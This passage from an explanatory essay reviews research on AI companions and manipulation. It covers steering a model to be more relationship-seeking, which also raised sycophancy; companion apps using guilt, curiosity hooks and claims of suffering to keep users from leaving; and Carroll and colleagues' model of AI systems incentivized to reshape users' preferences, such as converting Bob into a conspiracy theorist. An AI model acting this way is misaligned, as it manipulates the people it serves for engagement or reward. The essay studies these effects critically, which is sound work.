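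A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers to produce the next word. Kirk and colleagues trained another list of numbers, the *steering vector* (*v*), on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding one. They adjusted *v* until adding it to the activations made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the other more likely. During conversations, they added λ*v* to the activations at one layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, where the multiplier λ is the dose. At +1, the model's replies included jokes, expressions of feeling, claims of human experiences and expressions of interest in the bond with the user. At 0 the replies were as usual, and at −1 they were formal and impersonal.

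In a preliminary study with 297 people, a higher λ made the model seem steadily more relationship-seeking without making it noticeably less coherent. Giving a model written instructions to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can undo them. When simulated users asked for a different style mid-conversation, models that relied on written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

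The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. The trials therefore cannot separate the effects of friendliness from those of sycophancy.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five doses between −1 and +1. They also randomized whether the person discussed emotional topics or UK politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to the two trials, so comparisons between the trials are less reliable than comparisons within each.

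### Less appeal, more attachment

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points. About half of this drop came from people finding the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time, and the other half came from people finding the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging.

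The table compares the two kinds of version in the four-week trial. The first five rows are in points on a 0–100 scale, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD).

| What people reported | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging (average over the month) | +7.4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| The AI understood them | +10.3 |
| They were sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
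| They would seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (could be chance) |

Sadness at the end of the week, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially with the warmer versions. Growing attachment need not be a bad sign when the excitement fades, since attachment also grows in a good marriage as excitement fades. But couples normally come to understand each other better over time, and these participants felt that the opposite was happening.

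A single session with a warm model had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, so the increase in the main trial seems to have required repeated use.

Kirk and colleagues also found that separation distress rose while liking fell in 23.0% of individual participants, a pattern they associate with dependence. That figure alone means little, because ratings drift for many reasons and some people will show the pattern by chance. The comparison between groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the relationship-seeking version was combined with emotional topics, there was about one more for every 11 people.

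These findings are weaker evidence of wanting than the animal experiments. The researchers inferred wanting mainly from a statement about sadness, and the rise in sadness came largely in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. They also paid participants to attend, so the trial does not show who would have come back without payment. As a behavioral measure, they let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. But on average, people were about as likely to say goodbye to the cool versions as to the warm ones.

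The most useful finding for developers may be that engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, with λ at about 0.5. At a λ of +1, the model put people off. A companion that seeks a relationship too strongly may therefore create less attachment than a more restrained one. Kirk and colleagues also used an AI model to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of 0.28, so a further increase would have brought it closer to the peak.

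Developers who train on ratings of single conversations measure appeal when it is highest. In this trial, a rating from the first day would have overstated the warm versions' later advantage almost threefold.

### No discernible benefit

Conversations with the warmer versions improved people's mood immediately afterwards by about 2.5 points compared with the cooler ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. It did not appear in the standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social contact that people completed before and after. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations), which rules out all but a tiny average effect in either direction.

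After four weeks, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But compared with people in the single-session trial, the emotional group was no worse off and the politics group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations may have been a missed opportunity more than a direct harm. This interpretation is tentative because it depends on comparing the two trials.

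The participants were broadly representative of British adults, and most were probably not looking for a companion. The average effect could be zero even if very lonely people benefited, or if a few people who were already unwell were harmed.

### Five minutes and the next choice

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how talking to an AI affects whom people want to confide in next. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Regardless of their choice, the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The researchers instructed both the AI and the human listeners to be supportive, and participants knew which they were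 talking to.

Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger for a future emotional conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

Most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a person and then became more willing to do so again, rather than from five minutes with an AI drawing people away from each other. Of the participants assigned to the AI, about 68% had originally wanted it, and that share rose by only 2 points. Of those assigned to a person, about 62% had originally wanted the AI, and that share fell by about 17 points. The two questions were not identical, since the second concerned a future experience.

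Changes in participants' beliefs help explain this. Those who talked to a person found the listener much less judgmental than they had expected, and fear of judgment was one of the main reasons for choosing the AI. Those who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, even if they had asked for a person. But people who had asked for a person and got one received less support than they had hoped for. Participants who talked to a person spent only five minutes with a stranger, so these figures do not show how an AI compares with the people someone would normally confide in.

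The longer study lasted 28 days and included 981 people who had agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. At the beginning and end, they said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues. They could choose both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
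| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Here preference for the AI did increase, and because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the personal conversations must have caused much of the difference. The question also did not restrict "human" to strangers. These are still stated preferences, and Shi and colleagues did not check whether anyone later confided less in friends.

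### Learning or manipulation

The changes that Shi and colleagues found in the short experiments look much like ordinary learning, as when someone tries a new restaurant, enjoys the meal and goes back. The participants revised their beliefs about how supportive an AI would be after a relevant conversation with one. Nobody hid from them that they were talking to an AI, and the researchers did not select its replies for their power to bring people back, which the previous section's definition of manipulation requires.

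Learning from experience can still mislead people when their choices determine what they experience. Suppose a man avoids talking to his friends about his divorce because he expects them to judge him. He talks to an AI instead, and keeps going back because it doesn't judge him. He has learned something true about the AI, but he never finds out that he was wrong about his friends. In the experiments, people discovered this kind of mistake because the researchers assigned some of them to a human listener against their wishes. In ordinary life, an always-available AI makes it easier never to discover the mistake, even if no one is manipulating the user.

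One sign that distinguishes learning from manipulation is whether people's new beliefs follow from what the experience could show them. A five-minute conversation is good evidence of how supportive an AI's replies feel, but no evidence of whether relying on them for a year will be good for the user. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with the warmer versions made people 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are actually conscious. Those participants were responding to a friendlier manner, which is poor evidence of consciousness, especially when the researchers have produced it by adding a list of numbers.

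Someone who has learned that a thing is good should also lose interest when it stops being good, so it is important to measure liking, wanting and benefit separately. In the same trial, interest in AI companionship rose while enjoyment and the feeling of being understood fell, which makes experience of the benefits a less convincing explanation for the rise.

The cause of the preference also needs testing. In the 28-day study, people whose AI more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose an AI afterward, even after controlling for their assigned topic and initial preference. But people who share more feelings get more validation, so the sharing may have changed their preference instead. An experiment could keep the advice the same and vary only the validation. If validation alone moved people toward the AI, and a company had trained the model to validate them because it brought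 them back, that would be strong evidence of manipulation. If the preference came mostly from the advice, people would probably be learning that the advice was useful.

### Heavy use and loneliness

The 28-day study was part of a trial by MIT and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's main results. The trial randomly assigned people to one of the three kinds of topic and to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. It measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

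An early version of Fang and colleagues' paper reported that voice chatbots left people less lonely and less dependent than text chatbots did. That analysis adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which depended on the version they were assigned. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for something the treatment affects can create differences the treatment did not cause. In a revised analysis, Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Together with Shi and colleagues' results, this means that personal conversations changed whom people wanted to confide in without measurably changing how lonely they were.

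People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting scores. This is the trial's most quoted result, but the amount of use was not randomly assigned, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

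A longer study has the same difficulty. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged reported less time with other people in person and lower well-being. Early use was very weakly linked to lower well-being through continued use, at about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Because the follow-up survey measured engagement, time with people and well-being at once, it cannot show which changed first.

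*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites an earlier study by De Freitas in which talking to AI companions relieved loneliness, largely because people felt heard. In the longest part of that study, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. This is compatible with the month-long trials, since Kirk and colleagues also found that conversations lifted people's mood before the effect faded. Finding out whether the relief lasts would require a long trial with lonely people and a comparison group that spends the time on something else.

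### Saying goodbye

People can stop using an app much more easily than they can stop using an implant. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using Character.AI by the follow-up. Those who had originally used it mainly for companionship were no less likely to have stopped than the others, which suggests that using an app for emotional reasons does not necessarily make it harder to stop.

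Some apps make leaving harder. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular companion apps, chat for four exchanges and then say it was leaving, 200 times for each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional appeals to hold the user back, for example by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer without them. The rate was 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no such replies.

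The audit does not show whether the companies intended this. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, and a possessive vampire character, for example, may cling to users because they enjoy that kind of character. Still, Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot's reply varied by group, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

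| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaining that the user had not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

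Curiosity explained why the hint of withheld information worked so well, and anger explained some of the extra messages in every manipulative condition. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain the extra messages. In a coded sample of people who replied, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many stayed polite even when the chatbot was rude.

A second experiment with 1,160 people comes close to showing wanting without liking. The hint raised people's curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100, but those who got it expected no more enjoyment from continuing than people who got a neutral farewell. The hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

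These participants had only just met the chatbot, and guilt may matter more in a relationship that has lasted for months. They also said goodbye because the researchers had told them to, so they may have had less reason to hurry than someone who needs to sleep. A delay of a minute and a half does little harm unless it happens every night.

Users may punish apps for only some of these tactics. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating out of 100 was 74 after the pretend grab, 70 after "I exist solely for you," 46 after a neutral farewell and 43 after the hint of withheld information. Competition may therefore get rid of the crude tactics but leave the hint, the most effective one, in place.

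### When someone else ends it

Sometimes a company withdraws a system before its users want to stop using it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, restored it after users protested, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from X that used the hashtag #keep4o. People wanted to keep the model because of relationships built up over long use, but also for practical reasons, such as finding its replacement inadequate.

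Some users described the loss as a bereavement. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), one user who had named a companion Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reported crying all morning. People who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users, and their posts do not show how many people were upset or for how long. The trial by Kirk and colleagues does not show how long the sadness lasts either, because they took their last measurements as access was ending.

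Distress at losing something does not show that it was harmful. People also grieve for good friends and miss good doctors. According to Wu, OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5. But a user who says GPT-4o relieved their depression may have lost something that was helping.

A patient can depend on an implant without being manipulated. Stimulator batteries need replacing every three to five years, according to Nautilus, so patients need a clinic, a manufacturer and somebody to pay the bill long after the operation. If any of these fails, the relief may end, as it did for Mayberg's first patient when the current stopped. A patient who is desperate at that point has lost a treatment, like a person with diabetes who runs out of insulin, and nobody would call insulin manipulative. The woman with the dial was in a different position when she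 demanded her stimulator back, because she had asked others to take it away.

Making an assistant colder before withdrawing it, out of concern about users' attachment, may leave some users feeling worse. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of the people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterward, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% for the other four versions.

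## Whose judgement counts when the system has changed the judge

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who was admitted to hospital with mania three years after receiving a subthalamic stimulator. It reports that the stimulation had caused the mania and that a mood-stabilizing drug did not stop it. The man behaved chaotically, had an inflated idea of his importance, ran up serious debts and was not competent to make decisions. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood returned to normal and he regained his insight and judgment, but his Parkinson's symptoms became much worse. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) note that the margin for adjusting the stimulation shrank as his disease progressed.

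Pugh and colleagues compared one patient to Ulysses because he chose a stimulator and a psychiatric ward over being bedridden. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, explain that his doctors had to ask him with the stimulator off, because he could consent only then.

Competence, or capacity, is a legal threshold. Under the law of England and Wales, people have the capacity to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. By this standard, the man could decide in only one of his two states, and his doctors asked him in that one. The state in which a patient has capacity isn't always the one with the device off. Meier and D'Sa imagine Margaret, whose stimulator controls her epilepsy. When the stimulator is off, her seizures make it hard for her to retain and weigh information, so her doctors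 should make sure the stimulator is on before they ask her anything complicated.

The man made his choice when he was most desperate, which is a reason to doubt it, but few people think severe pain invalidates a patient's consent to an operation. He had already been manic, so he was also better informed than most people who make decisions about a future in which they will be incompetent, such as those who write instructions in case of dementia without ever having had it. Stimulation of most brain regions is not known to affect memory, so he could probably compare the two states from experience.

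He could not take the decision back, which is more troubling. As Meier and D'Sa observe, consent normally implies the ability to withdraw it, and the man lost that ability when the stimulation began. His doctors could have restored it by turning the stimulation down from time to time and asking him again, but each time he would have gone through a period of severe disability.

### Approval before, after and on reflection

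This man's case was simpler than many because he was competent in only one state. The OCD patient who wanted to keep the setting that made her happy may well have been competent with the current on, but the current had produced the happiness she was judging.

One solution is to trust the person's judgement from before the change, when the treatment had not yet affected it. Schermer reports that Reinhard Merkel and colleagues consider a personality change authentic only if the patient approved of it beforehand. Leentjens's patient meets this condition, but the OCD patient does not, because her happiness was unexpected and she could not approve of it in advance.

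This rule requires a lot of foresight and relies on judgment that illness may have distorted. A woman who has been depressed since adolescence may see no point in friendship, and therefore no benefit in a treatment that would make her care about it. The rule can also permit changes that turn out badly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. If his prior approval settled the matter, an assistant could push him into writing poetry and keep him at it however unhappy he became.

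Schermer instead gives authority to the person's judgment after the change, following David DeGrazia and a paper by Bublitz and Merkel. The person must be positive about the new trait, know how it came about and approve of that process. Nobody may have forced or secretly manipulated them into it. Schermer would find it reassuring if a patient approved both before and after, or with the device both on and off, but does not think autonomy requires this.

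Judging an influence by whether the person later approves of it lets people discover that they like a change they could not have imagined. But the influence can itself cause the person to approve of it. Requiring people to know what changed them helps only if the knowledge would trouble them, and a man whom an app has converted to a cause may be grateful to the app. Excluding secret manipulation would deal with such cases, but we would then need a way to recognize manipulation that doesn't rely on the person's approval.

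Scholars have had the same argument about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. As Carroll and colleagues recount, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves" afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgment, and requires people to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

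Another test, which follows from Frankfurt's account of the unwilling addict, is whether people endorse a desire on reflection. John Christman adds that they must not feel alienated from it after reflecting, without distortion, on how it arose. This test works well for the woman whose companion app made her feel guilty for going to bed. If she learned that the company had rewarded its model for long conversations, she might well reject her wish to stay up.

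It works less well when the influence has changed how the person reflects. Meier and D'Sa point out that patients often cannot separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, because the two merge into one story that seems coherent. Christman is right in principle to rule out distorted reflection, but somebody then has to say which state distorts it. A patient who is pessimistic with the device on and confident with it off could claim that either state distorts her judgment.

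### A model of changing preferences

Training an AI system requires a score, and that score has to come from some version of the user, so the developer has to take a position on whose judgement counts, even if only by accident. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

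The assistant can respect Alice's earlier judgment by refusing to place the order, or her present judgment by placing it. The problem is worse if the assistant helped change her mind. Suppose its developer trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned to soothe her worries about her health rather than encourage her to eat well, because soothing satisfies her more. She ends up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

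To analyze such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to allow for a person whose evaluations change. They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process and write it as ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of possible states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
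- A is the set of actions the AI system can take.
- T gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the system's action.
- R_θ is the score that the person would give an action and its result if they were in cognitive state θ.

Two features matter most. T lets the system's actions change the person as well as the world, and every version of the person can score every event, including events that happen while they are in a different state. In the same way, a sober person can have a firm opinion about what his friends should do when he is drunk.

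The model also defines influence precisely. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system could follow a policy of always doing nothing. The inaction baseline is the set of probabilities, under that policy, of the different paths the person's cognitive states could take. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an *incentive* to influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person.

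This definition is deliberately broad. It includes good influence, such as teaching, and side effects that do not benefit the system. But the baseline can be hard to identify. In an example about a news feed, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Turning off a brain stimulator brings back the symptoms of an illness, so inaction is not neutral there either.

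### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example of Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he is his original self. The original Bob wants the system never to show him such content, even if he comes to believe it, while the conspiracy theorist wants the system always to show it, even if he stops believing it.

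| Who is scoring | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

The scores for doing nothing come from another example in the same paper, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

Suppose the system maximizes the total of Bob's scores, each given by Bob as he is at that step. The first exposure scores −100, because the original Bob judges it, and each later one scores 100. Over *H* steps, constant exposure totals 100(*H* − 1) − 100 points and inaction totals 10*H*. Inaction is ahead 20 to 0 after two steps, but exposure is ahead 100 to 30 after three, and its lead keeps growing. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

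The choice of judge changes the result. The table compares three objectives over ten steps, starting with the original Bob.

| Objective | Who scores each step | Exposure at every step | Inaction at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is at that step | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Initial | Bob as he was at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Final | Bob as he is at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 10 × 10 = 100 |

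The final objective is the most dangerous. It gives no weight to the original Bob's protest, so exposure scores higher, 100 points to 10, even for a system that plans a single step.

The initial objective protects Bob here, but only because he was not yet a conspiracy theorist when the system started. If he had been, ten steps of exposure would score 1,000 and ten steps of inaction would score −1,000. If he later changed his mind, the system would try to change it back. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Periodically asking Bob for his preferences might not help, because if he were still a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for more of the same.

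Adding up Bob's scores assumes that 100 points mean the same thing to both versions of him. A defender of the real-time objective needs this assumption to argue that the system is right to convert Bob if he really gets 100 points of value from each theory. Carroll and colleagues show where the assumption leads with another case, in which the original version of a person gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, while the changed version gives them 25 and 20. Both versions therefore prefer the system to do nothing. Yet over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50 points, while influencing the person for nine steps and stopping at the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The real-time objective therefore favours influencing the person, which both versions oppose, because the changed version gives both options higher scores.

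Letting the original Bob lower his score for exposure until exposing him is no longer worthwhile doesn't solve the problem. The conspiracy theorist he would become could raise his own score in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

The scores in Bob's case are invented, so the case shows that an objective can go wrong but not how often. But the objectives resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time resemble the real-time objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Training on human ratings can resemble the final objective, because raters score a reply after reading it, when it may already have affected them. Carroll and colleagues stress that these correspondences depend on simplifying assumptions.

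### Planning less far ahead

A developer might hope to prevent harmful influence by making the system plan only a step or two ahead. This would protect the original Bob under the real-time objective. In general, a system cannot learn a strategy that takes longer than the period it trains on.

However, some forms of influence increase a system's reward immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will show it, while one that optimizes over a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait. But a longer horizon could also reward a system for building up compulsive habits, which take time to form.

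It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a company picks each video by predicting how long the user will keep watching during the session, and keeps retraining the predictor on the results. The system chooses only one video at a time, but under favorable conditions its behavior approaches that of deliberate long-term planning.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all and find that each has a serious flaw.

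| Objective | What the system maximizes | What it does with the original Bob | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The score from the person at each step | Converts him | Rewards turning people into versions who give higher scores |
| Final | The score from the person at the end | Converts him | Ignores everyone the person was before |
| Initial | The score from the person at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in early preferences, and can make the later person miserable |
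| Natural shifts | The score from the versions who would have existed without the system | Leaves him alone | Cannot aim for anything better than those versions would want, and can still cause bad influence |
| Constrained real-time | The real-time score, but only with policies that leave the inaction baseline unchanged | Leaves him alone | Rules out good influence, and often everything except inaction |
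| Myopic | The score for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Allows influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | The score from one version chosen as correct | Depends on the version chosen | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version | A policy that no version thinks worse than inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

The example of Derek, the reluctant poet, shows why it is not enough to ignore changes in the person. Without the assistant, Derek would keep wanting to be a poet, so the initial and natural-shifts objectives both evaluate his whole life by that ambition. An assistant optimizing either one would push him into poetry, even though, as a poet, he would rate his own life at −10 per step. An assistant can therefore change someone drastically while pursuing what he originally wanted.

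The privileged objective would solve the problem if developers could find the right version of each person. Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested using what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The philosopher Roderick Firth appealed to an ideal observer who knows everything. Developers can't consult either of these hypothetical judges, so they would have to guess their verdicts, which brings back the risk of paternalism.

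### Asking every version of the person

Carroll and colleagues designed the every-version objective themselves. Its central condition is that each version of the person, θ, must expect the system's policy, π, to turn out at least as well as inaction, π_noop, so that EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. The condition extends Pettigrew's rule for nudges to longer sequences of actions and to every version of themselves a person could become.

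Bob's case fails. Over ten steps, the original Bob scores exposure at −1,000 and inaction at 100, and his objection alone is enough to rule exposure out. Taylor's case passes. She cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and whichever she became, she would prefer that career. But both possible future Taylors, and the undecided one, think that staying stuck is worst, so an assistant may encourage her toward either career.

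Meier and D'Sa propose something similar for patients with brain stimulators. In their example, Ruth, an imaginary woman with Parkinson's disease, develops bowel cancer. Surgeons can form a stoma, an opening in the abdomen for waste, which would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place, or they can attempt a harder operation to remove the cancer. Ruth has the capacity to make this decision with her stimulator on or off, but the stimulator lowers her mood. When it is on, she thinks the harder operation is too risky and the recovery unbearable, but when it is off, she feels able to face both.

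A doctor who asked the patient only once would not discover that her answers disagree. Meier and D'Sa therefore want doctors to offer such patients the chance to answer twice, once with the current on and once with it off, allowing up to a few hours for its effects to fade. If the answers match, nobody needs to investigate further.

If a patient's answers differ with the device on and off, doctors could follow one of five strategies. One is to go by her answer in her usual state, which would mean the stoma if she normally keeps the device on. This fits the life she is leading, but her settings may change later. Another is to go by her latest answer, which gives her the most time to think but may depend on which state she was in that day. A third is to go by her earliest answer, which she gives with the least time and information.

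Doctors could also record Ruth's reasons in each state and show them to her in the other. This would probably give the most detailed picture, but it takes a lot of time. If she still gave two answers, there would be no neutral version of her to choose between them. Finally, doctors could change what they offer, perhaps by adding more help during recovery, until she picked the same option in both states. That isn't always possible, and if they removed too many options, the match between her choices would mean little.

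Several of these strategies have counterparts among the eight objectives. Following the latest answer resembles the final objective, following the earliest resembles the initial one, and redesigning the offer is an attempt to satisfy every version of the person. The law already favors the latest answer, since an earlier decision cannot bind a patient who still has capacity. By that standard, Alice gets her fast food, but she has no protection if the assistant itself changed her mind.

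If the versions of a person disagree, the every-version rule requires the system to do nothing. Ruth's doctors cannot treat inaction as a safe answer in their clinical check, because she has cancer. They also consult only two versions of her, both of which already exist, whereas the rule requires consulting every version of her that the system could create.

Doctors also test a patient's capacity before they count the patient's answer, and the model of Carroll and colleagues has no such test. Under that model, Leentjens's patient would have a say both when manic and when lucid. This might make no difference in his case, since he probably would have wanted the stimulator on in both states. In other cases, a capacity test would usefully exclude some versions of a person. It would not exclude Bob the conspiracy theorist, who may understand, retain and weigh information well enough to pass.

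The clinical check has limits too. It works better for patients who have a stimulator for a movement disorder than for those who have one for depression or OCD, who could suffer extreme distress when it is switched off. Doctors may not insist on the check if the patient has capacity. And since years of stimulation may alter the brain, switching the device off may not restore the person she was before surgery. Influence through words has this last problem from the start, since deleting her assistant will not bring back Alice's old opinion of fast food.

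### Why unanimity can forbid good therapy

The every-version rule lets people block therapy while they are still in the state of mind it is supposed to change. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought when he begins talking to a therapy chatbot. Without the chatbot, he might have come to question them. If he rates having those patterns challenged as worse than no therapy at all, the rule forbids the chatbot to challenge them, even if every later version of him would be grateful.

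The rule also becomes stricter as the system becomes more powerful, because it counts every version of the person that the system could bring about under any policy, including versions it has no plan to create. An assistant that could turn a student into someone who despises mathematics would need that person's approval before helping the student with calculus. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative, and suggest that if it leaves a system with nothing to do, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for a video feed but would be bad for a depression treatment, because untreated depression is also harmful.

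The every-version rule can also recommend influence that looks illegitimate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues call somewhat implausible, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. The rule recommends this because every version of Charlie thinks two units are better than one. But the frightened Charlie is anxious and disappointed, and he scores his situation at −5, down from −1.

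The rule requires only that people prefer the outcome to inaction, however the system brings it about. In Taylor's case, cooking and teaching both pass, so an assistant could steer her toward whichever career earned its developer a commission, and every version of her would still prefer the result to being stuck. Agreement among all versions of a person is good evidence that an influence left them no worse off than inaction would have, but much weaker evidence that nobody manipulated them.

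### Two cases with the same numbers

The scores for inaction came from Carroll and colleagues' other example, about a woman called Diana. She is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she is energized and wants the trainer to nudge her, even on days when she will be tired and object.

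Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, with "tired" in place of the original Bob and "energized" in place of the conspiracy theorist, and the actions have the same effects on her cognitive state. Any objective that uses only these scores and effects must therefore treat the two alike. The real-time objective gets Diana off the couch and turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while the initial and every-version objectives leave both as they are. Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana and the system should leave Bob alone cannot get both results from any objective of this kind.

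Not everyone will accept both answers. Carroll and colleagues point out that nudging Diana may be paternalistic, since she may have good reason to want to be left alone. Their argument depends only on the possibility that the right answers differ.

Carroll and colleagues accept that modelers could in principle add the missing information that makes the cases different. But they doubt that anyone could collect all the morally relevant information in practice, especially as scores, because methods for learning people's preferences also pick up their biases, moods and mistaken beliefs. They also acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express a preference about being influenced. The original Bob can give the conspiracy content a low score, but he cannot separately say that he does not want to become someone who enjoys it.

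More precise scores would not help much, since both versions of Bob could report their preferences perfectly and still disagree. Knowing how each change comes about would be more useful. By exercising, Diana learns something true about how she feels afterwards, and if she worries about her tired moods, she can ask for nudges in advance. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist by coming to believe things that are probably false, through a process he has already said he does not want.

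## Criteria for telling assistance from manipulation, and how to test them

Bob and Diana have identical scores, so useful criteria have to cover how a system changes someone and who chose the change, as well as how the person rates the result. Two philosophers have proposed such criteria for brain implants, and the European Union has put a narrower set into law.

### The TRICK criteria for implants

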